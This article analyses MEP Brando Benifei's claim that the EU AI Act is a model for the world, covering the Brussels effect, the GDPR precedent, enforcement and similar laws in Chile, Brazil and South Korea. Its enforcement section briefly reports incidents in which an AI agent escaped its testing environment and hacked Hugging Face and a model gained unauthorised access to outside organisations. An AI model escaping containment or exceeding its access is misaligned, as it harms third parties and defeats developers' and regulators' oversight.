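# Brando Benifei on the EU AI Act as a Model for the World

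## What Benifei has claimed, and the precedent of the GDPR

Brando Benifei is an Italian member of the European Parliament in the Socialists and Democrats, the main centre-left group. He and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, were the Parliament's rapporteurs for the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. A rapporteur drafts the Parliament's position on a law and negotiates the final text with the member states' governments. Since 2023 Benifei has argued that the AI Act can serve as a model for countries outside Europe. The usual precedent is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which has applied since 2018 and which many companies and legislatures far from Europe came to follow.

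Benifei was working on the subject before there was a draft law. *La costruzione dell'AI Act* (Benifei, 2025) traces the Parliament's ideas back to a special committee on AI in which he took part and whose final report appeared in 2022. In October 2024, after the law had passed, he became co-chair of the group of members who monitor how the Commission and the member states carry out the Act (Kroet, 2024, *MEPs Michael McNamara and Brando Benifei picked as European Parliament's AI overseers*). The same month he became chair of the Parliament's delegation for relations with the United States (Eunews, 2024, *EU Parliament, three Italian delegation presidents and five vice presidents*), a post he still held in November 2026. The delegation talks mainly with members of Congress and does not negotiate agreements on the EU's behalf.

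The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It sorts AI systems by the danger of their use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, among them social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of facial images. Below the bans come high-risk systems, which operate where a failure could do serious damage to health, safety or rights: software that sorts job applications or scores exams, for instance, or AI in robot-assisted surgery. Their makers have to meet requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight, though a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed those duties. Some systems carry only transparency duties, so that people know when they are dealing with a chatbot or looking at AI-generated content. A separate set of rules covers general-purpose AI models, the kind behind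 chatbots. All their developers owe some documentation, and those with the most powerful models must also monitor risks and report incidents. The Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce these last rules since 2 August 2026, as Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, explained in Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

### The claim in his own words

An early version of the claim dates from April 2023, when the Future of Life Institute had just published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of powerful AI. Twelve members of the European Parliament, with Benifei and Tudorache listed first, replied with *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament*. They wrote only that the regulation "could serve as a blueprint for other regulatory initiatives" in countries with different legal traditions. They also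 conceded that their draft, which dealt with specific high-risk uses, was incomplete. They wanted additional rules for the powerful general-purpose systems that had prompted the letter, as well as a world summit on AI.

On 14 June 2023 the Parliament adopted its negotiating position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Just before the vote, Benifei told his colleagues that they were sending "a clear message to the rest of the world" about how to regulate AI, according to the official record, the European Parliament's *Forordningen om kunstig intelligens* (2023). Afterwards he spoke of having "set the way for the dialogue" with other countries, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*. He did not predict in either remark that other countries would change their laws.

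He went further that November, at the Reuters NEXT conference in New York. Reuters' *EU AI Act to serve as blueprint for global rules, Benifei says* reported that he "expects" the Act to serve as a blueprint, but his quoted words are more careful. He said the risk framework "could be applied in a different format, less mandatory than the EU one". This may be his most useful statement on the subject, because it sets a low bar for following the model. A country that adopted the risk tiers as guidance for industry, without fines or inspectors, would meet it. Yet at the same event he praised the EU for making its rules binding. He said the law was in line with many of the voluntary commitments then in circulation in America and elsewhere, "but we put it in a law so that it's not a voluntary commitment". If the European version is worth having because of its legal force, a voluntary copy would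 lose much of its value.

When the Parliament approved the final text in March 2024, Benifei celebrated "the world's first-ever regulation on Artificial Intelligence". EU Reporter used the same phrase in its headline, *World's first-ever regulation on Artificial Intelligence becomes a reality*. The rest of his statement was about what Europeans would gain: limits on predictive policing, an end to emotion recognition at work, and a right to an explanation. He did not say on that occasion that other countries would follow. He returned to global language once the Act was in force. In the abstract of a keynote talk, he listed among its opportunities the chance to "establish global standards for ethical AI". Such phrases were common in Brussels at the time. The Council, which represents the member states, said when it announced its own approval in 2024 that the law "can set a global standard".

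Benifei made the boldest version of his claim in Washington. According to a press release of 18 September 2025 from RegulatingAI (2025), the podcast and policy forum that hosted him there, he said that the Act sets rules for products entering the European market, "which means that it regulates the developers everywhere in the world". He went on to name the United States, China and Japan, and concluded that "together we set global standards". He dropped his hedges of 2023 and also skipped a step in the argument, since a condition for entering one market does not become a global standard merely because the companies that must meet it are foreign. RegulatingAI's paraphrase is stronger still, saying that Europe's rules "inevitably" shape what developers do worldwide, but that word does not appear in his quoted remarks.

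His 2026 statements mostly concern other subjects. In April he questioned national parliamentarians about the slow progress of enforcement. In June, Italpress' *IA, Benifei "Rischi per democrazia, serve app Ue per partecipazione cittadini"* (2026) reported his warning about AI's risks to democracy and his proposal for an EU app for citizens to take part in public life. Jahangir interviewed him in October about the gap that the Commission left when it withdrew a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI. After the American midterm elections in November, he said in a statement on the European Parliament's website that Europe was ready to relaunch its dialogue with the new Congress. The Washington speech therefore appears to be his latest plain assertion that the Act sets standards for the world. The absence of a later one does not necessarily mean much, since his working group exists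 to follow the Act's implementation.

### Three claims that tend to travel together

Benifei, and the journalists who report him, often run together three claims that need quite different evidence.

One of Benifei's claims is that the AI Act binds foreign companies, which can largely be checked by reading the law. He puts it most exactly in an article by Mukherjee about a podcast interview, where he says that the Act applies to all developers "that want to put their products into the European market". That is narrower than "everywhere in the world" and closer to the law, since a company that keeps its systems and their results out of Europe has no duties under the Act.

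Some predict that other countries will copy the Act, but only the laws their legislatures pass can confirm this. When Benifei discusses the prospect, he has nearly always said "could" rather than "will".

Benifei also claims that the Act gives governments a shared vocabulary. In New York he called this a "common alphabet", useful for harder problems such as the use of AI in weapons. Two governments that mean the same thing by "high-risk" can negotiate more easily, even if neither passes a law like Europe's. This is the least demanding of his claims and the hardest to disprove. Weapons are an awkward example, however, because the Act exempts military systems.

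One of these claims can be true while another is false. The Act might bind every large American developer but have no influence on American law. A legislature on another continent might copy the Act almost word for word while the big developers continue to offer Europeans one product and everyone else another. Success of one kind is little evidence of the others, though the phrase "global standard" makes it easy to count one as all of them.

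### The Brussels effect

Most of this talk draws on a theory by Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University. She coined the term "Brussels effect" for what Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* quotes as "the EU's unilateral power to regulate global markets". The EU makes a rule for its own market, and companies extend it to the rest of their business because doing so pays. The power is unilateral because the EU signs no treaty and puts no pressure on foreign governments.

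Bradford sets out five conditions for this to happen. The EU needs a market so large that companies will not give it up. It needs regulatory capacity, which means officials with the expertise to write detailed rules and the power to punish those who break them. Its rules must be strict, since a company that already met a tougher standard elsewhere would satisfy Europe without changing anything. The rules must also apply to something that cannot move away, which Bradford calls an inelastic target. Consumers are the standard example, because a company that wants European customers has to deal with them where they live, whereas an investor can move capital to a country with looser rules.

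The remaining condition, non-divisibility, probably matters most for AI. It holds when a company cannot easily split its product by market. A firm that has built a version for Europe will sell it everywhere if maintaining a second version would cost more than the firm would lose by applying European rules to all its customers. Otherwise, it will build the second version, and the EU's rules will affect only the European market.

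Benifei has himself given an example of this condition failing, apparently without intending to. In *Supporting the development and use of trustworthy AI*, he says Europeans should be proud that food companies sell them a healthier version of a product, with fewer additives and colourings, than they sell in other countries. That is a success for European shoppers, but European rules failed to change the product sold elsewhere because the companies found it worthwhile to make two recipes.

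The effect can be de facto, where companies apply EU rules outside the EU although no law there requires it, or de jure, where other countries model their own laws on EU law. Bradford argues that the first can lead to the second, because companies that have already paid to meet the European standard have a reason to lobby for it at home, so that local competitors carry the same cost. But legislators can also copy a foreign law just because they admire it or need a text quickly. Privacy Laws & Business makes this distinction for the GDPR. It counts the GDPR's adoption by foreign legislatures among the most significant forms of the effect, but denies that Bradford's market mechanism produced it. The distinction has practical consequences for Benifei's argument. If countries imitate EU law because of what companies do, companies are the place to look first, whereas a delay or a bungled start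 in Europe could do a lot of harm if imitation depends on the law's reputation.

### How the GDPR spread

The GDPR is the usual example of the Brussels effect, and Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) cites it when defining the term. Three features of the law helped its influence spread beyond the EU.

According to *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion piece in The Brussels Times, the GDPR reached any company that handled the data of people in the EU, wherever the company was based, and its penalties were large enough to get the attention of boards. The maximum fine is 20 million euros or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. This forces a foreign company to follow European law in how it treats Europeans, but not in how it treats customers elsewhere, such as in Canada.

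The Canadian customer benefited because splitting the service was hard. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, reports that companies such as Apple and Google adopted GDPR standards across their global market, and attributes much of this to the difficulty of dividing up data flows and the internet. A company would have had to work out which customers counted as European, keep their data apart and run two sets of procedures, so a single worldwide privacy policy often looked simpler.

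Governments had their own motive for following the GDPR. The Commission can issue an adequacy decision, a ruling that another country protects personal data well enough for data to flow there freely from the EU. Companies in countries without such a ruling have to rely on special contracts and other safeguards, which cost money. A government that brought its privacy law close to the GDPR could therefore hope to spare its exporters that expense. Crum names California's privacy act of 2018 and Brazil's data protection law of 2020 as laws that the GDPR inspired, and says other countries were keen to meet the European standard because of the free flow of data. The analogy has a serious weakness here, because copying the AI Act does not give a country's companies general access to the European market for their AI systems.

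According to an analysis in the Italian business daily Il Sole 24 Ore, the GDPR's reach made Europe a global standard-setter, but the cost of compliance left many, especially small firms and start-ups, with the impression that the burden was excessive. Foreign legislators could see that cost as well as the rights the law protected.

Scholars disagree about whether AI is enough like personal data for the AI Act to follow the GDPR's path. Bradford wrote in 2023 that AI "may well be the next frontier of the Brussels Effect", but Crum notes that her book came out before the EU had settled the final text and never mentions ChatGPT. Crum is doubtful, because privacy law had a long history before the internet, while AI brings dangers that nobody can yet specify well. Some companies may also want regulation because it helps customers trust their products, so it is misleading to picture regulators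 and industry simply as opponents. Nor does the AI market need to become dominated by a few giants, as most of the internet economy did. (This last point looks weak for the largest general-purpose models, which only a handful of companies build.) Crum expects regulators in different countries, including the EU, to experiment and borrow selectively from one another. Crum acknowledges that this is a forecast, made in 2025 from the text of the Act and the nature of the technology, but it is a good reason not to assume that the GDPR's path is the default.

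### What Benifei himself takes from the GDPR

Benifei's own comparisons are relatively few and narrow. Shortly before the European elections of June 2024, he told Publyon, a public affairs consultancy, that "there is no way" the AI Act would dissuade non-EU companies from investing in Europe, and cited the GDPR as the earlier case. In Bradford's terms, this is a claim about market size, that the European market is too valuable to leave. The GDPR supports that claim, but the comparison does not establish the AI Act as a global model, because a company can stay in Europe and obey the law there while behaving differently elsewhere.

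A company can stay in the market without bringing every product to it. Alfieri reports in *European rules an added value also for companies* that Benifei, in a speech, answered large non-European companies that had held back new technologies from Europe and blamed unclear rules. He said the dispute concerned the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, and that the AI Act was "another thing".

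The same article contains a second comparison with the GDPR, a warning that companies should start adapting early and voluntarily so that they "are not left stranded", as happened when the privacy law came in. Alfieri does not name the speaker, but the sentence appears among Benifei's remarks and is very probably his. It also fits his advice to Publyon that businesses should join the AI Pact, the Commission's scheme for early compliance. Because this comparison is about how companies should prepare, it has no bearing on whether Brazil or Japan will pass a similar law.

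Benifei comes closest to describing the Brussels effect in the article with the food example. He complains there that critics have portrayed the GDPR as a law about cookie banners and forgotten that it is behind many of the privacy gains of users outside the EU. Crum's account of Apple and Google lends some support to this claim of influence abroad. Benifei gives no examples, and he does not say whether he means influence on companies or on legislatures.

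By 2026, Benifei saw the GDPR partly as an example of mistakes to avoid. *Échange interparlementaire* (Keuten, 2026), a report to the Belgian parliament, records his remarks to national parliamentarians in Brussels on 15 April. By March, only eight member states had named the authority that would serve as their central contact point for the AI Act, although they had been required to do so since August 2025. Benifei said experience with the GDPR had shown the problems that uneven resources and fragmented enforcement can cause. He argued that the negotiators had therefore given the central AI Office more responsibility under the AI Act, especially for general-purpose models, and he expected the Digital Omnibus to strengthen that office further. He also admitted that Europe struggles to attract and keep experts because private companies can offer much better terms. By his own account, the EU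 did not yet fully have regulatory capacity, which is one of Bradford's five conditions.

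## How the AI Act binds companies outside Europe

Benifei told an audience in Washington in September 2025 that a law governing entry to the EU market regulates developers worldwide. It does so through Article 2 of the AI Act, which defines whom the law covers and includes foreign companies in two ways.

Any company that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market has duties under the Act, wherever the company is based. A company that sells nothing in Europe can also have duties if someone there uses the output of its system, which is why The National Law Review's *Extraterritorial Scope of the EU AI Act* (2026) advises even firms without direct dealings in the EU to audit their AI. Suppose a bank in Milan hires a recruitment agency in Chicago, and the agency ranks the applicants with software on its own servers. The software stays in the US, but its ranking helps to decide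 who gets an interview in Milan, so both the agency and the software's maker may have to comply. This second rule applies to AI systems but not to the general-purpose models underneath them, and the Act's preamble confines it to output intended for use in the EU.

The duties depend on the product. The maker of a high-risk system must manage risks, meet requirements on data, documentation and human oversight, and check that the system conforms to the rules. In most cases the maker can do this check itself, a concession to business that Benifei pointed out to Publyon. Developers of general-purpose models must prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Companies outside the EU generally must also appoint a representative inside it, so that the authorities have someone to deal with.

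The Act enforces these duties with fines. For banned practices, the maximum is 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Developers of general-purpose models risk fines of up to 3% or 15 million euros, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Because the percentages apply to worldwide turnover, a company with sales of 100 billion euros, 5 billion of them from Europe, could be fined 3 billion at the 3% rate, or 60% of its European sales.

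Benifei is right that the Act legally applies to companies well beyond Europe. But Article 2 does not require a company to treat a customer in Texas as it treats one in Milan, so any practical effect on customers outside the EU depends on what a second version of the product would cost.

### When a company can split its product

An American company that makes software for ranking job applicants, a high-risk use under the Act, probably already trains different models for different clients and languages. For Europe, it can collect more representative data, test more carefully for bias and have people supervise the rankings, while still selling the cheaper version to clients in Texas. Some of the work will carry over to other markets, since a logging tool built for one model costs little to add to another, but human supervision will not, because the company would need more staff to offer it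 in more places.

A developer that trains one large model for all markets is in a different position. If it tests the model for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking, the findings hold wherever people use the model. If it then changes the training in response, everyone gets the changed model, because training another for the rest of the world would mean paying twice for the most expensive part of the work. (It could still put a filter on its European service alone, or release the model elsewhere first and finish the European paperwork later.)

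Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish between early and late "forking", the point in development at which the European version of a product separates from the other one. Changes to training data or to the model itself force an early fork, which is expensive to maintain. Late forks are cheap. For example, after European rules changed, Tesla reduced Autopilot's functions in Europe with a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

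They also distinguish fixed costs from costs that grow with the number of customers. They cite an estimate that a new quality management system costs 193,000 to 330,000 euros to set up and 71,400 euros a year to maintain. A company that has already paid for one in Europe may as well use it worldwide, but it has much less reason to extend a duty that requires more staff for every additional customer.

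On this basis they expected a strong effect in medical devices, because manufacturers tend to design one product for the whole world and would have to repeat expensive safety studies for a second version. They expected little effect in credit scoring or government uses of AI, where markets are already national or regional. In their summary they list some systems for managing workers among the most likely cases, but in the detailed discussion they say they are unsure about hiring software, partly because the signs of a good employee may differ between regions, which would give companies another reason to train separate models.

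Alex Engler was more sceptical in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, also from 2022. He thought it quite likely that developers of hiring software would follow the Act only for systems used in Europe, because software is easier to vary than manufactured goods. He made an exception for platforms like LinkedIn, whose algorithms learn from a single international network of users and are hard to divide by country. He agreed that the Act would change AI in regulated products around the world, but he expected foreign companies and governments to help write the technical standards, so the EU would not set the rules alone.

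These forecasts are closer than their headlines suggest. Their sharpest difference may be over the notice telling people they are talking to a chatbot. Engler expected most websites to show it to everyone because it costs so little to add. Siegmann and Anderljung replied that it costs just as little to show it only to Europeans, and thought it would spread if customers elsewhere came to see disclosure as a sign of honesty. They seem to have the stronger argument, since a low cost of compliance does not lead companies to apply a rule worldwide when limiting it to Europe costs just as little.

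Both papers came out before the EU had a final text, and events have tested only some of their predictions. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, which became law in the summer of 2026, postponed them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring software and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A company that sells the same hiring software in Milan and Texas may therefore not have changed anything yet.

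General-purpose models offer an earlier test of the Act's effect outside Europe. The Commission's original draft had no specific rules for them, but Siegmann and Anderljung knew that negotiators were discussing some and thought such an effect plausible for large providers if the negotiators agreed on them. The final Act includes such rules, which have applied since August 2025. Even here, it is hard to tell whether a company that tests one model for the whole world does so because of the Act. Several large developers were testing their models for dangerous capabilities before the Act required it, and Benifei himself said in 2023 that the law was in line with existing voluntary commitments.

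### Who signed the code of practice

The list of companies that signed the code of practice is the best public record of how developers responded. Independent experts drafted the voluntary code, published in July 2025, to show developers of general-purpose models how to meet their duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the most advanced models. Developers have the same duties whether or not they sign. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories get a simpler way to prove compliance and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that they could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

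Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies among the first to sign the code. The Commission's page lists 21 that accepted all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. TechInformed reported that xAI criticised the rest of the code for "overreach". Meta refused to sign any of it and said Europe was heading down the wrong path. No Chinese company was on the initial list, and none of the well-known Chinese developers is on the Commission's page.

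Benifei and his co-chair Michael McNamara welcomed the code as a compromise and a "first level of protection", according to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*, but worried about how it would work in practice. Those worries look reasonable given *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin. The lab looked for the training data summaries that developers must publish, found 39, and judged that another 20 were missing. Most of those it graded got a C for transparency and a C or D for usefulness. OpenAI had published a summary for one version of GPT-5.6 but not for another, and no developer listed the specific websites it had crawled.

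These summaries are a small example of European law having effects elsewhere, since a novelist in Toronto can read them as easily as one in Paris. But compliance is uneven. AIAL found only one summary from a Chinese developer, MiniMax, although DeepSeek, Alibaba and others had recently released models that some considered as capable as American ones. Benifei named China among the places whose developers the Act regulates. The Act does cover Chinese developers that offer their models in Europe, but most of them appear to have ignored the duty to publish a summary.

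It is much harder to tell whether signatories apply the code outside Europe. By signing, they commit to a way of complying with EU law but promise nothing about models they sell only in America. The data most often cited for a wider effect come from a Thomson Reuters Foundation study of 2,973 companies. Euronews reports that 47% of the firms citing the AI Act in their disclosures have their headquarters outside the EU, and wrongly presents them as having no legal obligation to follow it. As the same article later explains, a California company that sells AI in France is bound like any other. Only 13% of the companies studied had a formal framework for governing AI, about half of those mentioned the Act, and about half of the ones that mentioned it were based outside the EU. That leaves roughly 96 companies, or 3% of the sample.

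A mention in a policy document is weak evidence that a company changed its product. According to Euronews, the study attributes the alignment of Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI with parts of the code to the prospect of continued access to the European market. This supports the claim that the Act influences American companies. It does not show a de facto effect, because the study does not measure what those companies do for customers to whom European law does not apply.

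Some companies have instead kept products out of Europe or changed them only there. The Brussels Times describes American firms that responded to earlier EU laws by redesigning only their European services. Apple held back its Apple Intelligence features from the EU in 2024 and blamed the Digital Markets Act. There is no comparably clear case of a developer withholding a named product because of the AI Act. This fits Benifei's claim that the disputes over delayed products were about other laws, but companies often blame European rules in general, so it is hard to tell how much any one law contributed.

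### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them, restrict their access to the European market and impose fines. It used the first of these powers on 24 August, when the AI Office sent formal questions to developers, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, an article in Mätzler by a lawyer who represents such companies. Developers of the most powerful models got additional questions about how they handle serious risks. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

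Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has said that the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world, but she did not name them. In his interview with Jahangir, Risto Uuk cited a report by the news service MLex that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, all American companies. If so, Meta received a request even though it had refused to sign the code. Benifei's claim has held up well as a matter of law, since officials in Brussels are asking Californian companies how they secure their models and can fine a company that does not answer.

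Two of the cases have also exposed a limit of the law. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to press reports relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Some lawyers argue that the incidents fall outside the Act because it exempts research and testing done before a product reaches the market. Google reported a similar incident in September, and Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that legal experts question how far the Commission's powers extend.

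Virkkunen maintains that the Act is sufficient to deal with autonomous agents. If the lawyers are right, however, the Act covers what a developer sells in Europe but may not cover an unreleased model in a Californian laboratory, even when that model breaks into other people's computers. This gap matters for Benifei's argument because developers test their strongest systems before they sell them, so the Act could miss some of the riskiest moments in a model's development.

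Staffing is also a problem. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has complained that enforcement is too weak and that companies are not doing enough to avoid losing control of their models. The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. By early December 2026, though, the enforcement steps on public record were questions to companies, and it was too early to know whether the threat of a fine would change how companies build models.

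### Whether the Act holds Europe back

The delay to the high-risk rules revived an older dispute about whether the Act harms European companies. Benifei's view of the delay is unclear. In April 2026 he spoke about the Omnibus mainly as a way to strengthen the AI Office. La Repubblica's *Se l'Europa insegue Usa e Cina non è colpa dell'AI Act* ("If Europe is chasing the US and China, the AI Act is not to blame"), an article featuring him, appeared that June during the renewed dispute. Someone who believes the headline has little reason to expect a later deadline to help Europe catch up, but might still accept one to give companies and authorities time to prepare.

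His critics think the EU has its priorities wrong. Il Sole 24 Ore's *L’Europa, le regole e la corsa frenata all’innovazione tech* (2026) objects that the Act focuses on managing risk rather than creating value. A South Korean news article, *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026), gives an estimated cost of 29,300 euros a year for each high-risk system. A large American company with a compliance department can easily afford that, but a European start-up with ten such systems would pay nearly 300,000 euros a year. Siegmann and Anderljung feared that big companies would keep investing in Europe while small ones cut back, and doubted whether the Act's support for small firms would be enough.

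Benifei said in his 2024 Publyon interview that Europe was already behind because of its levels of investment and research and its access to data, and that the Act "has nothing to do with that". He wanted more supercomputing power, an industrial policy for AI and a single European capital market. He also argued that rules build trust, and that people who trust AI will use it more.

The timing supports Benifei's account of the existing gap, since Europe's lag is older than the Act and the high-risk duties that businesses complain about most do not yet apply. Even some critics accept much of his diagnosis. In an interview with Feleppa (2026), *AI Act, Epifani*, the head of an Italian foundation for digital sustainability, Epifani, complained of too many rules and too little investment. But he approved of the protections for transparency and high-risk uses, and said the real problem was Europe's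 industrial gap with the United States and China. The timing does not settle whether the Act will make the lag worse, because investors may avoid a market over rules they expect. The GDPR is not much help in answering this, because Siegmann and Anderljung found the evidence on whether it stifled innovation weak and inconclusive. Interviews with German start-ups pointed to no clear effect, while other researchers reported that it favoured large companies.

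Benifei's claim about trust has less evidence behind it. A hospital might plausibly prefer a diagnostic system that has passed a demanding check, but the Euronews figures don't measure whether customers buy more from companies that cite the Act. They show only that these companies tend to have better formal oversight of AI, which may simply mean that careful companies write more thorough reports. Benifei has also conceded a possible drawback. According to RegulatingAI, he said in Washington that he is "happy as a European to be less competitive on something" if certain values are respected in return.

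This trade-off affects the Act's influence abroad as well as Europe's economy. Siegmann and Anderljung warn that if compliance costs drive investment out of Europe, its share of AI spending will fall, and companies will have less reason to build their products around EU rules.

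## Whether other countries have copied the AI Act

Benifei was talking about legislation when he called the AI Act a possible blueprint, so the relevant evidence is the laws that other parliaments have passed. How many of them count as copies depends on how much a country has to borrow. A parliament might adopt only the idea that one general law should cover AI in hiring, hospitals and policing. It might also adopt the Act's definition of an AI system, its risk tiers or its duties for developers. Graham Greenleaf, in his analysis in Privacy Laws & Business, counts a foreign law as a Brussels effect if it emulates the Act "to a significant extent", and names Chile as a case.

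Some similarities between another country's law and the AI Act are only weak evidence of copying. Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, points out that the Act's definition of an AI system follows one from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that published principles for AI in 2019, so a country that uses the same wording may never have looked at the Act. Stricter rules for riskier uses are also a common idea in regulation. Better evidence would be a shared feature peculiar to the Act, such as its list of banned practices, or a statement by the drafters that they started from it.

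### Benifei before the legislators of the Americas

Benifei presented the Act to foreign legislators at an online meeting on 14 December 2023, less than a week after the EU's negotiators had agreed on its main terms. ParlAmericas, which brings together the 35 national legislatures of the Americas and the Caribbean, hosted the meeting. Its *Current Legislative Experiences in the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports more than 60 participants from 22 countries, including Italy and Spain. Some were parliamentary staff or academics. Benifei shared the panel with Kenneth Pugh, a Chilean senator, and Francesco Sorbara, a Canadian member of parliament. Legislators from Brazil, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay then spoke about their own countries.

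The organisation's summary does not quote Benifei or name the bills that participants discussed, though Chile, Canada and Brazil all had AI bills pending at the time. In its conclusions, the organisation calls the harmonisation of rules "key" but also asks legislators in the region to base their proposals on the "unique realities and needs in their countries", which falls short of endorsing a European model. The meeting shows that Benifei had the attention of people working on AI laws, but it is poor evidence that he influenced those laws, because all three bills predate it.

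### Chile, Brazil and their neighbours

Chile provides the clearest evidence of copying. The explanatory text of a 2023 bill, published by Diario Constitucional (2024), says that the bill is based on the European regulation. It also says that the EU adopted the regulation in 2021, but the Commission had only proposed it then. The bill therefore borrowed from a draft that had no specific rules for general-purpose models.

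President Gabriel Boric's government introduced its own bill in May 2024, and Congress merged the two, according to Centro de Políticas Públicas UC's *Ley de inteligencia artificial* (2025). Europe was one source, and a presentation from Santiago's chamber of commerce, CCS's *Proyecto Ley IA* (2025), also mentions principles from UNESCO and the OECD. The bill described in CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas* clearly resembles the AI Act. It has four tiers: unacceptable, high, limited and no evident risk. It bans social scoring, harmful manipulation and, with narrow exceptions, live biometric identification in public places. An authority would audit high-risk systems and could impose fines of up to 20,000 UTM, an inflation-linked unit, or roughly 1.5 million US dollars.

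Boric's successor, José Antonio Kast, wants a different law. In August 2026, T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026) reported that the science minister, Ximena Lincolao, had called the bill incongruous and criticised it for being based on European legislation centred on risk prevention and prohibitions. The government planned to replace the whole text, and looked to the United States and Singapore for ways to encourage investment. *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno en la ley* (Corvalán, 2026) reported experts' warnings that it would be difficult to cut bureaucracy without leaving people's rights unprotected.

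When the replacement did not arrive, the Senate's science committee unanimously approved the existing bill in principle in early November and set a provisional deadline of 4 December for amendments. The ministry was supposed to submit its own version by then too. Chile still has no such law. El Mostrador's column of 21 November, *Chile y OpenAI ante el desafío de regular la inteligencia artificial* (2026), criticized the continued lack of common rules requiring anyone to evaluate and audit high-risk systems.

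Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 has got further in parliament but has also stalled. It sorts AI systems into excessive, high and lower risk, and the Senate passed it in late 2024, after pressure from industry had weakened some of the high-risk provisions, according to a survey of national laws by Anda Bologa for CEPA, a Washington think tank. In June 2026 the president of the lower house said that progress depended on an agreement with the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). By July the vote had been postponed until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). On 1 October the lower house was still discussing the bill, along with 37 other proposals that members had attached to it (Senado Federal, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*,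 2026). It was still a bill on 5 November (Caldero, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*, 2026).

The Brazilian bill is tougher than the AI Act in some respects. Almada describes its framework as inspired by the AI Act but with more weight on fundamental rights. Caldero explains that the bill would also make AI developers pay copyright holders, which the AI Act does not do.

Peru has had an AI law since 2023 and updated it in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Latin American AI proposals draw on EU risk-based regulation*, which summarises an article by the International Bar Association. CEPA finds that Peru's rules echo the European ones, but cites analysts who doubt that the country has the oversight bodies to make them work. Lawyers whom the bar association consulted said one reason for Latin America's interest in the EU model is that it suits parts of the region's existing regulatory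 culture, especially in data protection and cybersecurity.

Norway is bringing the AI Act itself into its national law, as it does with much EU legislation, because it takes part in the single market through the European Economic Area. This makes it different from countries that have copied the Act, although it is sometimes listed with them.

### South Korea and the rest of Asia

South Korea's AI Basic Act is the most important test case, because Korea is a rich country with its own AI industry and its law is already in force. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) calls Korea the first jurisdiction outside the EU to enact a comprehensive AI law. The National Assembly passed the act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026.

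Its central category is "high-impact" AI, which *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (2026) treats as equivalent to the EU's high-risk class. The category covers systems in areas such as health care, energy and water supply, police use of biometric data, and the assessment of pupils. Foreign providers must appoint a local representative, as they do in Europe.

CEPA nevertheless describes the law as light, saying developers "simply file a risk review" with the ministry and need no outside audit or thick technical dossier. This exaggerates the contrast with Europe. *The Law of Stop* (2026), which works from the official English translation, lists what companies need for high-impact AI: a risk management plan, plans for explaining the system and protecting users, human oversight, and documents to prove all this. These requirements closely resemble the European ones, and most makers of high-risk systems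 in Europe don't need an outside audit either.

The real gap is in the bans and the penalties. Korea has no list of forbidden practices, and its fines stop at 30 million won, about 21,000 euros, which a large developer would hardly notice. (The science minister can also order a company to stop violating the law, and *The Law of Stop* reads this as a power to halt a high-impact system until the safeguards exist. That would hurt a good deal more than the fine.)

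It is much less clear that Korea took its rules from the EU. The National Assembly combined 19 bills that its members had introduced since May 2024, so the law has domestic origins. But the European Parliament had approved the AI Act in March 2024, and the Korean drafters almost certainly knew about it.

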